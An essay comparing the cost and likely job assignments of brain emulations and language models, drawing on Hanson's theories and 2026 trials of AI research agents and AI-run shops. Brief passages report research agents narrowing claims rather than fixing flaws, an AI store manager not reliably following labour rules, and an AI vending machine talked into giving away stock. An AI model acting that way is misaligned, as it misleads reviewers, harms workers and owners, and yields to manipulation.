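The emulation calculates brain activity in steps of 100 microseconds. At human speed, it has 100 microseconds to calculate each step, and at five times human speed it has 20. All the chips must finish one step and exchange signals before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million cells, and updating those cells takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, this leaves about 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times human speed, the whole step would have to take 10 microseconds, which is too short even for updating the cells. The memo concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed.

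Even that may be optimistic. When a signal reaches a connection, the chip has to read and rewrite up to 64 bytes, and by the memo's estimate, such scattered access would achieve only 10–30% of the memory's peak speed. On those figures, 20,000 chips could supply data fast enough to run the emulation at one to six times human speed, depending on precision and how well programmers arrange the memory.

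An emulation could run faster on more chips because each chip would simulate fewer cells, but signals take time to travel between chips. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected a typical emulation to think about a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, a computer would have a tenth of a microsecond to complete each simulated step of a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so chips spread across a data centre could not exchange signals quickly enough. Hanson's emulations would need either a much more compact computer or a model that tolerates longer steps.

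Speed also affects the price of labour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks five times as fast as a person costs $8,000 for the equivalent of one hour of human thought.

### How far the answer could move

The same rental price of $2 per chip-hour gives very different costs under different assumptions.

| Assumption | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations per second, counting arithmetic only | 15 | $30 |
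| The same, with one byte of memory per connection | 2,125 | $4,250 |
| The memo's central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| The memo's estimate with every connection kept | 37,500–62,500 | $75,000–125,000 |
| The memo's estimate without event-driven updating | 400,000–1 million | $0.8–2 million |
| The 2008 roadmap's electrophysiology level, arithmetic only | 150 million | $300 million |

An emulation looks cheap on Carlsmith's estimate only if we ignore memory. Storing one byte for each of 170 trillion connections takes 170,000 gigabytes, which requires over a hundred times as many chips as the arithmetic does. One byte can record a connection's strength as one of 256 levels, but it leaves no room to record where the connection leads, which takes about 36 bits if any cell can connect to any other. A compressed emulation would need either wiring regular enough for the computer to work out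 from a rule or far fewer connections than the brain has.

But the 2,125 chips would use less than 1% of their arithmetic capacity, so the emulation might run faster than a person. At ten times human speed, it would cost $425 per hour of thought, close to what some consultants charge. Reaching that cost would require roughly a thousand times less arithmetic and much less memory than the memo's main case, with no loss of skill. Nobody has shown whether either reduction is possible.

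### Why language models are cheaper to share

A language model's weights usually don't change while it runs, so a single copy can serve many users at once. When a chip reads a weight from memory, it can use that weight in many conversations before reading the next. The system has to keep a separate record of each conversation, but each record is tiny compared with the petabytes that an emulation needs.

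Emulations that learn can't share memory this way, because each copy's connections change differently and the computer has to store a full set for each. Even short-lived copies, such as Hanson's spurs, could share only part of their memory. The list of which cells connect to which would stay the same over a day, but the record of each connection's recent use would differ almost at once. The copies' cells would also fire at different times, so a chip could seldom read a connection once and use it for several copies.

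One copy of a leading language model occupies about 8 to 16 H100s, according to the memo. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could hold 1,250 to 2,500 copies, each able to serve many users. If future models take 100 chips each, the same chips could still hold 200 copies.

The number of available chips would also limit how much work emulations could do. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. All of these chips together could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. Those 20 would be equivalent to a workforce of 100 if each thought five times as fast as a person.

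### Emulations against wages and AI prices

The memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thought costs $8,000 to $40,000 at one to five times human speed, which is 40 to 200 times the professional's rate. The gap is wider for most workers, since the average American private-sector employee earns less than $40 an hour.

Cheaper chips would narrow the cost gap between emulations and human professionals. If the cost of computing halved every three years, an emulation at five times human speed would match the $200 professional after about 16 years, and one at human speed after about 23. Memory may not become cheaper that quickly. Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of AI, so they would help emulations compete with living people more than with AI.

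An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 14 megawatts costs $1,400 an hour, before cooling.

The cost gap with AI is larger. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens to write a 2,000-word document. The memo puts the price of a leading model at $10 to $30 per million tokens, so the document would cost 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that spent several hours on it would cost on the order of a million times as much.

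This overstates the difference for difficult work. AI systems may generate far more text while reasoning than appears in the answer, and they may need many attempts. Suppose an AI system costs $20 per attempt at a hard job, and an emulation always finishes it in four hours of thought, at $8,000 an hour. The emulation costs $32,000, so the AI is cheaper if it succeeds more often than once in 1,600 attempts. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each attempt, at $200, the AI needs to succeed more often than about once in 145 attempts to be cheaper.

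At these prices, the AI's unreliability alone would rarely make the emulation the better choice. The emulation would have to do work that the AI almost never manages, or work where failures are too damaging or too hard to notice for repeated attempts to be acceptable. In the first worked example of a technical report, the emulation was a better choice than the machine software because it cost only $6 an hour. An emulation running at human speed would reach that price only if it needed three chips instead of 20,000, or if the chips became nearly 7,000 times cheaper.

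### What the largest simulations have achieved

Large simulations help check these estimates because their running times include delays that operation counts leave out. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated a network of 86 billion simplified nerve cells, about as many as a human brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues give the hardware as 14,000 graphics processors. According to the memo, the simulation ran at about 1/120 of real time, so an hour of brain activity would take five days to simulate.

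| Year reported | Computer | Simulated nerve cells | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | K computer, Japan | 1.7 billion | 40 minutes |
| 2020 | K computer, Japan | 68 billion, cerebellum only | Nearly 10 minutes |
| 2024 | 14,000 graphics processors | 86 billion | 2 minutes |
| 2025 | Fugaku, Japan | 9 million, mouse cortex | About half a minute |

The number of cells can be misleading. Most of the human brain's nerve cells are small ones in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and have only a few inputs each. The 2024 network had 47.8 trillion connections, less than a third of the 170 trillion in the cost estimates. The 2025 simulation, by teams including the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications, had almost 10,000 times fewer cells than the 2024 one but modelled them in much more biological detail. It still ran slower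 than real time on one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

None of these was an emulation of a person. Lu and colleagues used the kind of brain scans that hospitals make, which can't show individual connections between neurons, so a network built from them doesn't contain anyone's knowledge.

If the chips in the 2024 run had cost $2 an hour each, an hour of simulated brain activity would have cost about $3.4 million. That is over 80 times the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour for a more detailed brain at human speed. Better programs could close some of the gap because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, AI engineers have spent a decade learning to use thousands of chips efficiently, while neuroscientists have only recently begun. Until someone runs a large event-driven model with realistic cells, the $40,000 estimate is mostly a target.

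### Chips built for someone else's software

Even if emulations and AI ran on the same hardware, today's chips would suit AI much better. Most of an H100's arithmetic power is in its tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense grids of numbers. Language models consist mostly of such multiplications. In a brain, each cell sends signals to only a couple of thousand others, scattered among billions, so a dense grid of its connections would be mostly zeros.

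The two cost estimates disagree about how much of a chip's speed a brain simulation can use. Zanichelli and colleagues credited a cluster of 100,000 H100s with over 100 exaflops, or 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 10¹⁵ per chip. The memo objects that this speed depends on the tensor cores, which a brain simulation can't use. Without them, an H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, or about 130 trillion at lower precision. Someone running an emulation would pay for the whole chip but use at most about an eighth of its advertised speed.

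Computers' arithmetic has also improved faster than their memory, which puts brain models at a disadvantage. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates that every two years peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold, memory speed only 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. The American supercomputer El Capitan does over 42,000 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would just about hold the memo's emulation before any steps to save memory.

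Language models fit modern chips partly because researchers chose methods that suited the hardware. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks benefited from graphics processors, which engineers had designed for video games. Once the networks became profitable, chip companies began designing chips for them, which gave researchers another reason to prefer methods that ran well on those chips.

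Running both on today's chips therefore gives a fair estimate of what an employer would pay, but it is biased against emulations as a test of which software is better. A chip designed for emulations would have far more memory for each unit of arithmetic and faster access to scattered data. But chip companies need many customers to recover the cost of a new design, and emulations at $40,000 an hour would attract few.

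Neuromorphic chips come closest to what an emulation needs. Like the brain, they keep memory beside the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a signal arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections. Intel's Hala Point, a research system installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections.

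About 75 Hala Points would provide as many cells as a human brain, but matching its 170 trillion connections would take over 1,300. Each Hala Point contains 1,152 chips, so the whole machine would need about 1.5 million. These chips are much smaller than H100s, and the memory beside their circuits takes up a lot of space. Intel says a Hala Point draws at most 2,600 watts, so the full set would draw up to about 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of what 20,000 H100s can draw. Intel also claims the system can run all its cells 20 times faster than a brain does. If a machine 1,300 times larger could do the same, an hour of thought would cost much less, but sending signals between so many units might slow it down.

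The cells in such systems are also simpler than those in the memo's model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin-Huxley cells are hard to simulate with event-driven methods because their voltages change continuously. The advantage also shrinks in dense networks that fire often, where tracking signals can take as much work as it saves. Neuromorphic chips would therefore help most if a fairly simple model of the nerve cell were enough to preserve a person's skills.

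Neuromorphic chips would also end strict hardware parity. Today's language models would gain little from them because the models are built around dense multiplication, so emulations and language models would each run on the hardware that suited them. An employer would then have to compare what each could do for the same money.

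## Which jobs would go to emulations and which to machines?

At $8,000 or more for an hour of thought, an emulation would be worth running only for work that machine software almost never does well. Hanson uses his theory of brain code to predict which work that would be. He assumes that hardware is cheap for both emulations and machine software, so his predictions are about which kind of code suits a task, and an employer would still have to check the price.

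### Hanson's assignments

Machines get small, simple tasks, because an emulation has to run a whole brain even to check a form for a missing signature. They also get tasks that a short series of steps can solve, such as calculating sales tax, and tasks that need fast, exact communication across a system larger than one brain. For example, a retailer with 300 shops needs one accurate count of its stock, which 300 managers could not maintain by phoning each other.

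Hanson also expects machines to do well at tasks that change quickly. Written software rots as people adapt it, but this does little harm if next year's problem will need a new program anyway. He thinks brain code rots more slowly, so its advantage grows the longer a task stays the same. He therefore expects emulations to do stable tasks, especially broad ones, where a good decision depends on many different considerations.

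| Property of the task | Predicted winner | Hanson's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small and simple | Machine | An emulation would have to run a whole brain |
| A short sequence of steps is enough | Machine | The same |
| Needs fast, exact communication over a wide scope | Machine | Communication between brains is slow and unreliable |
| Changes quickly | Machine | New code is needed soon anyway, so rot matters less |
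| Outside the conditions brains evolved for | Machine | Old brain systems are less flexible there |
| Old, stable and long-lasting | Brain | Evolution's long search for good organisation pays off |
| Broad | Brain | Brains combine many mental tools well |
| Tangled with many other tasks | Brain | The same, and brains already do most of the linked tasks |

Hanson describes several of these as weak tendencies that hold when all else is equal, and they often conflict. For example, the founder of a new company faces broad questions that change every month. The breadth favours a brain and the pace favours a machine, and Hanson gives no weights for deciding between them. He also reached these rules by reasoning rather than measurement. In the abstract of a later talk, the University of Virginia Library's *Where Does Automation Win, in the Short Run and Very Long Run?*, he uses jobs data to explain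 which jobs computers have taken over, but economic and systems theory to say where human-like minds might stay competitive.

Applied to a firm, the rules put brains at the top and machines at the bottom. Hanson concludes that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". A dispatcher has to respond quickly to a narrow situation that changes by the minute. A director can respond more slowly but has to consider many more things, which change less from year to year. Large programs have a similar structure, with narrow routines at the bottom and broader control at the top.

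### Tangled tasks

Rank is only a rough guide, because some junior jobs depend on many other people's work. In Overcoming Bias' *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson treats all work as a network in which two tasks are linked if someone has to coordinate them, and the link is stronger when the coordination is more detailed. A task is tangled if it sits in a densely linked part of this network, even if it has few links itself. Booking an operating theatre may involve only one other timetable, but that timetable depends on surgeons, nurses, beds and emergencies.

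Work can be tangled without being difficult in the usual sense. Finding an hour when ten busy people can meet takes no special talent, but each reply can rule out times that the earlier replies allowed. Factorising a large number is hard but not very tangled, because nobody else's work has to change while the program searches. Hanson also counts links to the physical world, so a gardener has a fairly tangled job even when working alone, because the plans depend on soil, shade and frost.

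Robin Hanson counts planning, judging quality, checking compliance, selling, resolving conflicts, motivating people and giving advice among the more tangled tasks. The less tangled ones include monitoring, estimating, moving objects, operating machines and repairing equipment. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, he says human-like minds would probably win more often in law, marketing, regulation, planning, management and governance. He notes that tangled jobs tend to pay more and to be in the centres of the largest cities, which suggests that employers already find them hard to fill well.

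Hanson expects automation to start with the loosest parts of the network, as someone untangling a pile of cables would. Brains should stay in use longest in the densest parts, because brains have many different mental tools that work well together. Someone planning a budget remembers how the last one went wrong, does some arithmetic, and guesses how a colleague will take the news, within a few seconds. He argues that programmers have built separate substitutes for many of these abilities but have little idea how to combine them.

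A large language model weakens this argument, because a single trained network already does arithmetic, recalls facts and guesses at people's reactions.

### Why tasks stay where they are

Hanson expects each kind of code to have momentum, meaning it tends to keep the tasks it already does. One cause is recent investment, since a firm that has just trained its staff to handle insurance claims has less reason to buy software to do the same work. The other is that code connects more easily with code of its own kind. People can settle a vague request in a short conversation, and programs can exchange a million records without a mistake, but a person and a program working together may each need the other's output translated.

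The second cause can be written as a simple condition. Call a link mixed if a person does one of the linked tasks and a machine does the other. Moving a task from a person to a machine makes all its links to people mixed, and its links to machines stop being mixed. The move therefore pays if:

**saving on the task itself > cost of a mixed link × (links to people − links to machines)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine would save $10 each time it did a certain task, and that each mixed link, between a person and a machine, costs $3. The task has six links, five to people and one to a machine. Moving it to a machine would add four mixed links, or $12, so it stays with a person. If one of the five neighbouring tasks done by people moves to a machine, the extra cost falls to $6, and this task moves too. That may make it worthwhile to move the next one. A group of tasks can therefore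 stay with people for years, and then the whole group can move to machines quite quickly.

It also protects the workers already in place, whether or not they are human. An emulation would be cheap to connect to a department of people, but as expensive to connect as a living person in a department where machines already did most of the work.

Hanson thinks entrenched designs can last a very long time, and gives the living cell as an example. Cells evolved to survive alone. Large animals then evolved as enormous collections of cells, each of which still has its own outer barrier and makes nearly everything for itself. A large animal without cells might be more efficient, but evolving one would have meant starting almost from scratch. Hanson suggests that human minds could similarly become the standard parts of a future economy. One commenter replied that human designers can redesign things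 deliberately and have far more resources than in the past, so a small share of today's effort might soon catch up with old designs. I don't think the cell example answers this objection, because it shows only that evolution, which is a very slow process, did not replace cells.

Connecting emulations with machines would also be easier now than when Hanson wrote. He sees a major advantage for human minds in the way tools, standards, contracts and language have all adapted to them. A payroll program can't use most of these, but a language model can read a contract, write to a supplier and fill in a form designed for people. Its training on human text gives it some of the compatibility that Hanson expected only descendants of brains to have.

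### Dividing up a product launch

Suppose a firm is about to launch a new electric heater. Hanson's rules would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Task | Main properties | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether and when to launch | Broad, linked to every other task | Brain |
| Plan the budget and schedule | Broad, linked to most tasks | Brain |
| Negotiate with retailers | Tangled, mostly with people | Brain |
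| Confirm that the heater meets safety law | Tangled, fairly stable | Brain |
| Design the advertising campaign | Tangled with price, brand and retailers | Brain |
| Choose which advert each website visitor sees | Small, changes by the hour | Machine |
| Keep stock counts for 300 shops | Fast, exact communication over a wide scope | Machine |
| Calculate sales tax | Simple and sequential | Machine |
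| Answer customers' questions | Mostly small, occasionally tangled | Unclear |

The difference is clearer when something goes wrong. If the thermostats will arrive three weeks late, the stock system only has to change a date, but the launch manager has to choose what to do. If the manager waits, the heater will miss the first cold weeks and the firm will break a promise to its largest retailer. A different thermostat would arrive on time but need a new safety test. Launching in fewer shops would avoid both problems but waste much of the advertising. Each option changes several other people's work, and the manager has to judge which of those changes matter.

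Answering customers' questions doesn't clearly suit either emulations or machines. Software can work out how large a room the heater will warm, but a customer whose curtains have caught fire raises questions of law, safety and publicity. The firm could give the routine questions to a machine and the rest to a person. Hanson mentions such reorganisation as one way to make automation possible. The boundary between the two kinds of work therefore depends partly on how the firm divides work into jobs.

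An AI agent has already handled a much simpler launch. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which an agent had to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the app reached the store for about $1,000. Development took 45 minutes and accounted for only $25 of that total. The agent did the whole job, but it had no retailers to satisfy or staff to manage, and the experiment did not require anyone to want the app.

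### Long projects

The years since 2018 offer a test of these predictions, with living people standing in for emulations.

The best-known measure of how well machines handle longer work is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

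If "details" meant tasks that take a person a few minutes, machines have clearly moved beyond them. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a long task isn't necessarily a tangled one. A programmer may spend 12 hours on a problem that affects nobody else. Peter Kirgis, a researcher at Princeton, accepts the common criticism that the tasks suit AI models unusually well. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), he also argues that a 50% success rate is of little use, because projects consist of many tasks in a row. At that rate, the chance of completing three tasks in a row is 12.5%. At 80% per task it is 51%, so he prefers METR's figures for 80% success.

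A 50% success rate on each task is more useful when failures are noticed early. If a test follows each of the three tasks, the agent repeats only the one that failed and needs six attempts on average. If the fault appears only at the end and the agent has to redo all three, it needs an average of eight full runs, or 24 attempts. In tangled work, faults often appear late and in another department, so the same success rate is less useful there.

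Records of ordinary use show a similar pattern. A report in Anthropic's Economic Index series, which analyses how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design. These jobs mostly involve less tangled work, as Hanson would predict.

### Research

Research is a harder test because a discovery in one part of a project can change what is worth doing in all the others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that might mislead a model. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money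 for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand about the main problems, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. An earlier benchmark helps explain their pessimism. Kon et al. (2026) reported in *EXP-Bench* that leading agents produced complete, working experiments in only 0.5% of cases, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

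The papers were poor, with one scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both experts found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on weak data. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never fundamentally changed course and eventually argued that no such detector could exist.

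AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This looks very much like failure at a tangled task, because they treated the project as a list of separate repairs when the main fault was the choice of data, and fixing that would have meant redoing almost everything that followed from it.

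But no person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors spent months on them. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and the agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

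Change appears faster in Anthropic's own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also tested whether models could choose the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

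These results are compatible with the failed papers, because a supervisor can stop an agent that is heading for a dead end, and choosing the next step is easier than realising that the last fifty were a mistake. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is hopeless. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest at much the same things. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its models capable, while the Princeton team leans towards scepticism.

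Brains are still better at the big-picture part of research, but that part has become a smaller share of the work. In 2018 a researcher would have had to supervise nearly every experiment. By 2026 an agent could run hundreds of experiments and might choose what to try next, and the researcher's advantage lay mainly in deciding their purpose.

### Running a business

Management is central to Hanson's list, and the start-up Andon Labs has tested AI agents as managers by putting them in charge of two real businesses. One agent, Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Another, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since the same month, at first using Google's Gemini. The agents order goods, set prices and plan shifts, while people serve the customers.

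Both agents were good at setting things up. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and some canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. A member of the Andon Labs team said this happened because the model could take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so it no longer had access to old orders.

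Early reports gave very different impressions. Landymore wrote on 12 May that the café had taken $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that there were fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

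Over the summer, Mona found that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste fell, but people who came in for lunch found nothing to eat and left, and some said they would not return. Mona had treated waste as though it had no connection to sales, a connection that a barista could see from behind the counter.

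The shop in San Francisco did no better financially. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months it had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The AI had cost about $20,000, or $4,000 a month. At $40,000 an hour, $4,000 would pay for six minutes of an emulation's work.

Luna was also slow to deal with staff problems. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting its own attendance policy. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) adds that Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Lab staff then reviewed Luna's recommendation and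 carried it out. Another employee told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity".

Some of these failures come from poor memory. An emulated manager would learn on the job and probably remember buying 3,000 gloves. But poor memory doesn't explain the empty food counter or the $48 book, which look like poor judgement about how one decision affects another.

Neither trial included a similar business with a human manager, so they can't show how much of the loss the agent caused. The San Francisco shop pays $7,500 a month in rent, nearly twice its average monthly sales, and many people would have lost money there too. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, the publicity may be worth more to the company than a profit. The evidence that people manage better is therefore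 only suggestive, and it rests more on particular mistakes than on the financial results.

### Worse, or not yet reorganised?

A person may keep a task because machines do it worse, or because the firm hasn't yet changed the way it works. Hanson's claim about integration concerns the first cause, and momentum is an example of the second. A trial can separate the two by giving a machine the whole task and the access it needs. The research and shop trials did roughly this. Mona was free to order pastries, so a slow organisation can't explain its failure.

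The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits the pace of development at Anthropic, because people can't check code as fast as Claude produces it. Suppose a project used to take 60 hours of writing and 40 of review. If writing becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes 40.6 hours, so it is only about two and a half times faster overall. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

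The firm might remove the delay by letting machines review the code, but it would have good reason to keep human reviewers if they catch faults that AI reviewers miss. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI wrote more of them, and reversals did not become more common. Some of the earlier review may therefore have been habit, although reversals don't reveal every fault. The momentum condition also predicts the fall in review, since review becomes easier to hand over once machines do the writing.

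People sometimes keep a task because somebody has decided that they should. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and can overrule the agent if it breaks the law. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour rules, so in this case the restriction matches a real weakness in the agent. However, a rule that a person must sign a document does not show who would draft it better.

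An emulation could benefit from all three causes, but for different lengths of time. In a firm that had not yet reorganised, it could take over a job without anyone changing the forms, meetings or reporting lines, but it would lose that advantage once the firm reorganised. Any advantage in judgement would last until machines improved.

### Which assignments have held

| Assignment | Record by November 2026 |
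|---|---|
| Simple, sequential tasks and wide, exact communication to machines | Held, but machines already did most of them in 2018 |
| Fast-changing tasks to machines | Partly held |
| Directing research to brains | Held so far, on little evidence |
| Running a business to brains | Probably held, without a human comparison |
| Interpreting, communicating and advising to brains | Losing ground |
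| Writing software that has to last to brains | Failed at some firms |
| Moving objects and repairing equipment to machines | Mostly not yet happened |
| Law, regulation and governance to brains | Cannot yet be judged |
| Stable, long-lasting tasks to brains | Cannot yet be judged |

Fast-changing work affects programs and the models that write them differently. When an agent can write a simple app in 45 minutes, a firm can discard programs as its needs change, much as Hanson expected. But the model usually learns nothing after training, so someone has to give it any new information it needs.

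Hanson's advice fails most clearly for software. He recommended human programmers for code that people would need to modify for a long time, and for work that required broad knowledge of other systems. Anthropic now has Claude write most of its code. The evidence on how well such code holds up over time is mixed, so the company may yet regret this.

Communication and advice are also less secure than their place on the tangled list implies. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that businesses using Claude through their own software concentrated on coding and office work, and that 77% of this use followed patterns of automation. Gilman's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (2025) describes managers who consult AI about major personnel decisions. The managers still decide, but AI now provides some of the advice. Kirgis tested models in simulated customer service,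 where another model tried to persuade them to break company policy. Earlier models gave in easily, but the four most recent never did. Human customers may be more inventive than the model used in the test. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock.

In the café, software manages and people carry the trays, the reverse of how Hanson expected organisations to divide the work. Andon Labs chose this arrangement as an experiment, so it doesn't show what the market prefers. But it was possible only because language models can attempt a manager's work, while machines still lack much of the physical skill that a café needs. Hanson had classed moving objects as one of the less tangled tasks, so tangling alone is evidently a poor guide to which jobs machines will take first.

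Law is hard to judge because its tasks vary so much. On its own page, OpenAI, which sells GPT-6 Astra, quotes a customer's testimonial. The customer, a legal technology company, praises the model for noticing unsupported assumptions and turning gaps into drafting positions. The testimonial is about preparing documents, not deciding a case or taking responsibility for advice. Courts and regulators also require people in many roles, so machines could become better at the work long before the number of lawyers reflected it.

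The prediction about stable tasks will take longest to test, because no language model has yet done the same job for even ten years. Hanson assigns these tasks to emulations on the grounds that well-organised code keeps its value over many years of small changes.

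## Do brains still learn more from less experience?

The brain's ability to learn on the job is the strongest technical reason left for preferring brain code, though machines have recently caught up in part of it. Anyone who keeps the same job for ten years has to go on learning it, because the rules, clients and tools change. A new employee can pick up an office's habits from a few examples without forgetting her old job. If her work is physical, she also has manual skills that engineers have struggled to reproduce.

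### Words heard and words read

Children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, that is 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times the child's total. An adult is a fairer comparison for office work. Someone who took in 10 million words a year would reach 400 million by the age of 40, and Qwen3's training text would still be nearly 70,000 times as large.

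These ratios exaggerate the difference, because Qwen3 also learned more than a hundred languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming. A better comparison would train a model on as many words as a child encounters and then test it on what children know. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, comes close to this by limiting the training text to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one.

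The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues collected the following results.

| | Words in the training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best BabyLM entry | 10 million | 81% |
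| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | About 90% |
| Adults' combined answers | | 96% |

Ten million words are evidently enough to learn much of English grammar, and the next 90 million add only five points. But small models do badly on some constructions that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", although the first is nearer the start. GPT-2 models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and Bazin and colleagues found that they did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million.

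The models also get help that children don't. They may go through their text up to ten times, so a model in the main track can process a billion words in all, 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a much larger model.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round matched a language model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. All fell short of people on a broader set of language-understanding tasks, and no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner. The 2026 round added Dutch and Chinese. The best grammar scores on its multilingual leaderboard in early May were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

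In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a later entry that led the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the English training text. The entry kept to the word limit, but the model that prepared its text had been trained on far more words than any child encounters. The entry is good engineering, but its reliance on that model makes it weak evidence that networks can learn as children do.

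### What a child has besides words

A child also gets information from sight, touch and conversation. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total. If each fibre carries roughly one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in over 100 trillion bytes, about as many as there are in Qwen3's training text. Much of this is repetition, since a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to speak well, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

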